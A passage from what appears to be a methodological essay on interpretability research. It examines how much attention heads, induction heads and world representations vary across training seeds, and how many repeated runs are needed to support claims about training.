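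Baherwani and colleagues tested the bottleneck directly by raising the heads' attention scores on the relevant bits. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with this help converged in under 1,000. Calculating the answer was therefore easy once the model attended to the relevant bits.

Their other task used one-dimensional cellular automata, in which a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The correct pattern of attention is simple, but longer rows make it harder to find. With 512 cells per row, no model improved in 10,000 steps. When the researchers again raised attention to the relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length. This fits Guo and Liu's finding that all their runs learned to infer cellular automaton rules when each token came with its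 cell's neighbourhood.

More attention heads helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that training searches for a useful pattern in each head separately, so more heads give more chances to find one. This could also explain why larger Pythia models learned to copy earlier and more reliably. But the search may work differently for copying text, because a copying head has to find its target from the content, while the synthetic patterns depend on fixed positions.

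### Heads that appear on time but in different layers

Other measurements of the Pythia runs give a much more regular picture. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) followed heads that attend to the previous token, which are one ingredient of copying. For each head, the score is the average share of attention that each token gives to the one just before it:

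score = average of A(i, i − 1) over all tokens i after the first

Here A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. Trott tracked the highest score of any head in nine seeds at each of four model sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters.

In every seed, this score rose sharply around step 1,000. The rise began between about steps 512 and 2,000, and slightly earlier in larger models. The curves of same-size models trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99.

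The correlations are high partly because all the curves start low and end high. Trott used 16 checkpoints, mostly from the first 1,000 steps. If one run jumped from low to high at step 1,000 and another at the next checkpoint, step 2,000, their correlation would be 0.86. The average of 0.99 suggests that most pairs rose closer together than that. Differences of a few hundred steps could still go unnoticed, because so few checkpoints lie near the rise.

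Heads with the same function formed at the same time across seeds, but their location was much less regular. In the 14M model, which has six layers, the strongest head appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same pattern with more precise timing. They studied how models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", by looking for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. They tested nine seeds of the 14M model at all 154 checkpoints. In every seed, attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

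These may be largely the same heads that Trott found, because the disambiguating word always came directly before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott inserted extra words in the original 14M run, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads attended mostly to "of", the new previous token, while the other still attended to "friendly". The split between layers therefore probably repeats the earlier finding and isn't independent evidence from another ability.

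In that run, disabling the two heads in layer 3 made the model worse at separating word meanings. A researcher who disabled layer 3 heads in a seed that uses layer 4 might see little effect and wrongly conclude that attention to the earlier word doesn't matter. Researchers have to locate the function again in each run, just as they have to refit a probe.

### Induction heads and the training recipe

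Copying also depends on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has appeared earlier and the current token is A, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured when these heads form. They gave each model a random sequence followed by a copy of it. For each token in the copy, they scored each head by how strongly it attended to the token that came next in the original sequence. They fitted straight segments to the score of the top-scoring head over training and took the first bend as the onset.

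For most settings, they trained one model. For six combinations of batch size (the number of sequences per step) and context size (the number of tokens in each sequence), they trained three models, each from a different seed. The 95% confidence intervals for the onset were narrow in all six, although a rare late run could still be absent from a sample of three.

The recipe mattered far more than the seed. Aoyama and colleagues fitted this formula for the number of steps before onset:

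steps = e^13.26 / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)

With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives an onset at about 2,800 steps. Raising the batch size to 512 brings the onset forward to about 780 steps. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference.

For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context length of 2,048, the formula predicts an onset at about 390 steps. Many changes in Pythia become visible later, around step 1,000, but the predicted onset is the first bend in the curve, before the head is strong. All the Pythia seeds use the same batch size and context length, so the formula predicts the same onset for each.

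The Pythia seeds also share a learning-rate schedule. The rate rises during roughly the first 1,400 to 2,000 steps, about when many linguistic features and heads appear, so some of the regular timing could come from the schedule. Training Pythia seeds with a longer or shorter rise would show how much the timing depends on it.

Whether induction heads form depends on how often the training text contains repetition. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text with different rates of repetition and found a clear boundary between those that formed the heads and those that did not. In the grammar experiments, results varied most across seeds when the data favoured neither rule. Results might also vary across seeds near this boundary, but checking that would require repeated runs there.

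### Four maps of a small language model

The overall arrangement of a model's heads can also be consistent across seeds. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer language model with about three million parameters from four seeds, changing both the starting weights and the order of the data. They asked which of the model's 16 heads support or oppose each prediction.

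Wang and colleagues' measure, susceptibility, is based on small changes to a head's weights. If the changes that make the model worse overall also make a particular token less likely, the head probably supports that token. If they make the token more likely, the head probably suppresses it. Each token in its context gets 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues used these numbers to draw a two-dimensional map that places tokens with similar numbers close together.

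The four seeds produced very similar maps, with some differences. Word beginnings, numbers, spaces and repeated patterns tended to occupy the same regions, and the maps developed in similar ways over training. The arrangement of token types is more informative than the maps' long, thin shape, which is weak evidence because a single direction accounted for 95% of the variation between tokens in the main seed at the end of training.

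Two seeds can produce similar maps even if heads with the same number do different jobs in each. Renumbering the heads would reorder each token's 16 numbers without changing the distance between any two tokens, so the map would look the same. The result is therefore consistent with the one from Pythia, where similar functions formed in different places.

### Why the timing looks regular in some studies and scattered in others

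The studies that found regular timing and the one that found scattered timing differ in what they counted as an onset.

| Study | What has to happen | Runs per setting | Timing across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | Any head attends strongly to the previous token | 9 | About steps 512 to 2,000 |
| Rivière and Trott | A head attends to the word that settles a meaning | 9 | Largest change at steps 1,000 to 2,000 |
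| Aoyama and colleagues | The best induction head starts to strengthen | 3 | Narrow range for each recipe |
| Baherwani and colleagues | The model gives the right token for one prompt | 10 | Scattered, and sometimes never |

Model size can't explain the contrast, because Trott and Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models over the same range of sizes. The onset of copying still varied between runs at 160M and 410M, where every run succeeded. Size mainly affects how many runs succeed and how early.

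How training time is measured explains part of this. Onsets at steps 512 and 2,000 differ about fourfold, but they are only about 1% of a full run apart. The same fourfold difference between steps 10,000 and 40,000 would be about a fifth of the run. But the way time is measured can't explain why some runs never learned to copy.

Differences in threshold also contribute. A head's attention can strengthen gradually, but an answer counts as correct only when its probability exceeds that of every other token. If the correct token moves from last place in the model's ranking to second, accuracy doesn't change. This can delay the measured onset, though the delay was small in a model that Aoyama and colleagues examined closely, where accuracy on repeated sequences rose shortly after the induction head appeared.

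The task itself is the best-supported explanation. Baherwani and colleagues used the same runs and the same definition of onset for all four tasks, yet even small models learned to complete repeated words early, while some never learned to copy the longer string. Copying requires several heads to work together. If it needed two particular heads, and each formed independently in 80% of runs, both would form in only 64%. When a measure takes the best head in the model, only one head has to form. If any one of three heads would do, and each formed independently in 80% of runs, at least one would form in 99%.

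This would mean that the components of copying appear reliably but their combination does not. Researchers could test this by measuring the previous-token head, the induction head and the copied answer in the same Pythia runs, using many prompts and all 154 checkpoints. If both heads formed on time in the late runs, the delay would come from combining them. If one of the heads formed late, the regular timing of the best head would have hidden variation in a head that the task needs.

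## What a single training run can and cannot show

Researchers usually find a world representation in one network and repeat the training later, if at all. A single run can establish that this particular network has a world representation, and that training of this kind can produce one. It can illustrate the claim that such training produces one in all or most runs, but it can't establish it.

A single training run can be enough to show that something is possible. With one Othello network that had a board representation, Li and colleagues showed that a network trained to predict sequences can learn more than surface statistics, meaning a long list of correlations in the data. Some researchers had argued that such networks learn nothing else. The result would stand even if nine other seeds failed to produce a board representation. Li and colleagues did have to rule out memorized games, so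 they trained another network on 20 million games that never used one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. On games that weren't in its training data, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

A claim about one model needs thorough tests of that network. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of Othello variants. In one variant, only the outermost two trapped discs flip, so the same moves can be legal in both that game and standard Othello but lead to different boards. In a network trained on both games, they found a small group of components that determines which rules it applies. They tested these components on sequences legal in both games, measuring the probability the network gave to next moves legal in only one. Standard Othello's moves received 48% of that probability. Steering the components one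 way raised the share to 68%, and steering them the other way lowered it to 1%. Within layer 5, one attention head mattered most, and it ranked first in all 1,000 resamples of the test sequences.

This is strong evidence about that network. But all 1,000 resamples used the same weights, so they don't show that a retrained network would rely on the same head, or on any single head.

A claim about training covers networks that nobody has trained yet, so it needs a sample of runs. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe the same distinction in research on data attribution, which looks for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if researchers reshuffled the data and retrained the network, while others estimate how much each example contributed to one finished network. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often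 confuse the two.

### What a series of successes rules out

Suppose that a fraction f of all possible runs fail to form the representation. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeds, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure if 1 run in 10 fails |
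|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% |
| 3 | 63% | 27% |
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 50 | 6% | over 99% |

The 95% in the top row means that one success rules out only the highest failure rates. It doesn't mean that failure is likely.

When some runs succeed and others fail, the same reasoning gives an exact 95% interval for the true success rate. Two of the five permutation-tracking networks learned the associative algorithm, which gives an interval of 5% to 85%. If the true rate were 5.3%, two or more successes in five runs would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 85.3%, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

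These figures assume that the repeats are independent draws from all the runs the claim covers. Sharing the data order can break this assumption. Suppose that half of all data orders always cause failure and the other half never do, whatever the starting weights. If ten runs use different starting weights but the same data order, there is a 50% chance that all ten succeed. The researcher would then report a failure rate below 26% when it is really 50%. Tuning can cause a similar problem. If a researcher adjusts the learning rate until the run with seed 42 forms the representation, that run shouldn't count as one of the n successes, because the learning rate was chosen to make it succeed.

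A small spread in a continuous score cannot replace these bounds. Suppose that nine runs in ten end with a probe accuracy of about 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.003, and the tenth ends at 0.50. Three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and their standard deviation will then be about 0.003, although the figure for all runs is about 0.14. The smaller figure measures how much successful runs differ from one another, not how often runs fail. Judging only by the number of runs, the tiny spreads that Brodjian and colleagues found across three Othello seeds are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

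### How many networks stand behind the main claims

Several well-known papers on world representations are based on fewer networks than a reader might assume. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can read the Othello board if the labels are relative to the player about to move. They used the weights that Li and colleagues released, so the two papers analyze the same network.

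Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from processes with known hidden states. One process has three hidden states and emits one of three letters at each step. An observer who sees only the letters can at best assign a probability to each state. Plotted in a triangle, these sets of probabilities form a fractal, and a linear regression recovered the fractal from the network's 64 final-layer activations. The paper describes one network trained on this process and one trained on another. Its appendix repeats checks on the regression 1,000 times, such as fitting it to shuffled data, but does not repeat the training.

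In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) fitted probes to public checkpoints of language models and trained no networks of their own. They tested how well the probes could decode a pairing stated in the prompt, such as which task belongs to which name. For their comparison of two kinds of decoder, they state that they evaluated one model seed and that the error interval does not cover variation between training seeds.

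| Work | Networks trained for the paper | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One described for each of three sets of games | 1 |
| Nanda and colleagues | None; they reused one from Li and colleagues | No new runs |
| Shai and colleagues | One described for each of two processes | 1 |
| Yuan and Søgaard | Seven architectures | No comparison of repeats |
| Chawla and colleagues | Eight, each on a different game or mixture | 1 |
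| Ravulapalli and Chadha | None; mainly public models of eight sizes | 1 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Several training methods for two cube sizes | 5 |
| Brodjian and colleagues | Thirty, in ten environments | 3 |

Chawla and colleagues used seed 42 for all eight networks in *MetaOthello* and trained each only once, because of limited computing power, so the networks are not eight repeats of the same experiment. They also share an architecture and a vocabulary, so they may have started from identical weights.

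The Othello papers give better evidence together than separately. Li and colleagues, Chawla and colleagues, and Brodjian and colleagues trained five networks of nearly the same design on random games of standard Othello, and probes could decode the board from all five. If these were independent runs of one training recipe, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 45%. The true bound is probably higher, because a researcher who couldn't decode the board from a first network might have changed the recipe or never published.

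### What counts as the same finding in another network

A claim about training also has to specify what would count as the same result in a different network. Trott proposes five "axes" along which findings can correspond. He takes the idea from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells by their function, timing and connections even though no two brains are wired identically. The Othello examples below are illustrations and do not come from his paper.

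| Axis | What the networks share | Example for an Othello board |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Some component does the same job, wherever it is | Editing the stored board changes the predicted moves |
| Development | It appears at a similar point in training | Probes can read the board after a similar number of games |
| Position | It is in the same layer or at a similar relative depth | The board is complete about halfway through the layers |
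| Relations | It interacts with other components in the same way | Later layers use the stored board to find legal moves |
| Configuration | It has a similar location or shape in the space of weights or activations | The directions for the 64 squares have the same arrangement |

For a world representation, the function axis corresponds roughly to whether it is present and the development axis to when it forms, while the other three axes describe its form. Two networks can match on some axes and differ on others. In Pythia, for example, previous-token heads formed at the expected time but in different layers.

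Chawla and colleagues compared how probe directions are arranged relative to one another, using a method that would also work across seeds. They trained one network on both standard Othello and a version with scrambled names for the squares, then compared the probe directions for the two games. The cosine similarity was 0.03, about what chance would give. Rotating one game's directions, with a single rotation per layer, raised it to 0.98. Random directions also reached about 0.68 after the best rotation, so a similarity of 0.70 between two seeds would be almost no evidence of a shared arrangement.

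Even networks that compute the same function can use different numbers of units to do it. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that had learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence so far contains an odd or even number of 1s. For every possible set of units in each network, the researchers replaced the units' activations with those from a different input and checked whether the network's answer changed to match that input. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A researcher who had trained only one network would probably have reported three units, with no sign that a third of the networks need only two.

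### Objections to Trott's proposal

Trott argues that generalization matters because many interpretability researchers are looking for universal mechanisms. If there were none, they would have to start again with every new model. He accepts that generalization would not matter if the research were only meant to describe individual cases.

Automated tools might make it easy to start the analysis again for each network, but Trott argues that researchers would still need terms to describe how thousands of analysed networks agree and differ. This seems right. Automation would also help with repeated training runs by reducing the work needed to analyse each extra seed, though not the compute needed to train it.

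Another objection is that two circuits that match in function should count as the same. Trott concedes that function is probably the only axis that has to match, but argues that the others still add information and that a match on several axes gives more confidence that the circuits are the same. This matters for his own study, which measured where heads attend and did not test what they contribute to the predictions, so on its own it doesn't fully establish even the match in function.

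The study could also seem too narrow, since it covers a very simple kind of head in one family of models. Trott replies that if findings generalize anywhere, they should generalize there. This makes it a good first test, but a positive result is weak evidence about harder cases such as a board representation, which, like string copying, needs several components to work together.

The last, practical objection is that most language models come without extra seeds or checkpoints. Trott thinks the problem is even worse, because commercial and research interests determine which models exist, so public models are not a representative sample. But he points out that a question can be important even if it is hard to answer. Some public model families include checkpoints or repeats, and a study of position needs only the final weights.

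### Making training the object of study

Biderman and colleagues see a finished network as a snapshot of a training process. They want researchers to explain that process, because such an explanation would apply to every network the process produces. They write that most studies of circuits examine a single model and often a single checkpoint.

Examining only finished networks can mislead. For example, neurons that respond to only one class of image once seemed a promising way to understand networks. Later work found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training, which nobody could have learned from the finished networks alone.

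They also point out that averaging over seeds is a theoretical choice, because it treats the differences between runs as noise. That makes sense for a question about the typical Othello network. But when the seed determines which of two algorithms a network learns, researchers need to explain the difference between runs, which an average would hide.

In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, change the course of a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property. Sceptics say that training is too random for such a theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to describe random processes well. The reply is fair, but it strengthens the case for repeated runs, since a theory that predicts how often something happens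 can only be tested on many runs.

### The case against requiring repeats

Repeating a training run with different seeds is too expensive for large language models, and smaller models can't always stand in for them. Pythia has ten seeds at sizes up to 410 million parameters. But Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a probe at a fixed middle layer couldn't reliably read the pairings in the prompt at 160 and 410 million parameters, though it could at 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. The models with repeated runs are therefore too small to show how much this ability varies with the seed.

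The argument is much weaker for the small networks behind most claims about world representations. Brodjian and colleagues needed 19 to 26 hours to train each Othello network, so ten seeds would take 8 to 11 days on one graphics card. Shai and colleagues trained networks with only about 140,000 weights in their layers, less than 1% as many as an Othello network. High costs are a good reason not to run repeats, but they don't make one run better evidence for a training claim.

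**Deployed models are single objects that researchers can study directly.** Someone who wants to know whether a particular deployed model tracks some state doesn't need to know what other seeds would have done. He and colleagues show how strong this kind of evidence can be. They made 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of them by direct intervention. They also derived the minimum number of interventions needed on average to establish a claim:

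minimum number = ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the accepted chance of a false claim, and D is the average information each intervention gives for distinguishing the real mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, a claim needs at least 300 interventions. But interventions on one model give evidence from only one training run, so adding more would not show what another seed would produce.

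Even a claim about a single trained model can go out of date if developers keep training it. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted a probe to a base language model and applied it unchanged as the model trained further on coding tasks. The probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe reached 0.792, so part of the loss came from using an outdated probe. Auditors would have to test each new version, and knowing how much networks vary between runs would help them judge which findings are likely to carry over.

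**Agreement across architectures may be stronger evidence than agreement across seeds.** Yuan and Søgaard say that their seven architectures provide "considerably stronger evidence" of an Othello world model than earlier work did. This is reasonable for the claim that many kinds of language model can form one, because training GPT-2 with ten different seeds would not show whether BART can.

There is also a mathematical argument in favour of their approach. If architecture i fails in a fraction f_i of runs and each architecture is trained once, the chance that all seven succeed is

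(1 − f_1)(1 − f_2) … (1 − f_7) ≤ (1 − average f)^7

Seven successes therefore put an upper bound of 35% on the average failure rate of these architectures, the same bound that seven successful seeds would put on the failure rate of a single architecture. In both cases, the runs have to be independent.

But the upper bound on each architecture's failure rate is still 95%. If each architecture failed in one run in ten, all seven single runs would succeed 48% of the time. Comparing different architectures also can't isolate the seed's effect on when a representation forms or what form it takes. Runs across architectures and runs across seeds are evidence about different things, and neither is stronger in general.

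**Theory can make repeats unnecessary.** Shai and colleagues make an argument similar to the causal-state argument for Othello. If it is right, any model that predicts as well as possible must contain the information in an ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state, whatever seed it was trained with.

A training run may never learn to predict well, and some of the cellular automaton runs did not. A model that does predict well need not represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves one of their two tasks perfectly without representing them that way. So the linear form is one that training happened to produce, and repeated runs are needed to show how regularly training produces it.

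### A practical design

Ten seeds are a sensible default for a small network. If all ten form the representation, the failure rate is probably below 26%. Claiming that training almost always works requires more runs, since it takes 59 successes in a row to bring that bound below 5%. More runs also help when the results are split. Five successes in ten give a 95% interval of 19% to 81% for the success rate, while 25 in 50 give 36% to 64%. A pilot of three runs can reveal large variation, but it can't show that variation is small.

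The main set of repeats should vary the starting weights and the data order together, since both would change if someone else repeated the work. If the training data is generated, researchers should report whether each seed also gets new sequences. To separate the two effects, a researcher could pair each of four sets of starting weights with each of four data orders, for 16 runs. These runs share weights or data, so they are not 16 independent repeats. Running one seed twice with identical settings would show whether the hardware alone can change the outcome.

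Researchers should choose seeds and thresholds before they see the results and report every run in the paper, including those in which training failed.

| | Measure in every run | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Probe score on new data, baseline scores and the effect of an intervention | Successes out of n, with an exact interval; failed training listed separately |
| Onset | Probe score at every checkpoint | The two checkpoints between which each run crosses the threshold, and the runs that never cross |
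| Form | Best layer, type of probe needed, and tests that separate known algorithms | The number of runs with each form, and the similarity between seeds compared with chance |

Onset can fall outside the range of the checkpoints. In one of their analyses, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the probe already beat its baseline at the first checkpoint, so they could say only that onset came at or before that point. Similarly, a run that hasn't crossed the threshold by the last checkpoint should be kept in the analysis and recorded as having no onset by then, because leaving it out would make the average onset look too early.

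Papers should also report how much the measurement itself varies. "Seed" is a misleading word here. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), it refers to the choice of test prompts and not to training. That choice can matter a great deal. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the circuits found in a network changed when the researchers resampled the data used to find them, even though the network stayed the same. Repeating the measurement on each network makes it possible to subtract this noise:

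variance between networks = variance of the scores − variance from measurement

If the scores of retrained networks have a standard deviation of 0.05 and repeated measurements of one network have a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard deviation due to differences between the networks is about √(0.0025 − 0.0016) = 0.03.

Not every analysis has to cover every seed. Rivière and Trott repeated some of their experiments across the seeds of the smallest Pythia model and ran their full analysis in one larger model. To study a world representation, researchers could probe all ten runs but do the slower work of finding the algorithm in only three: one where the representation formed early, one where it formed late and one where it didn't form. They would then have to report that they chose these three for their outcomes, because runs chosen this way can help explain why runs differ but not how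 often each form occurs.
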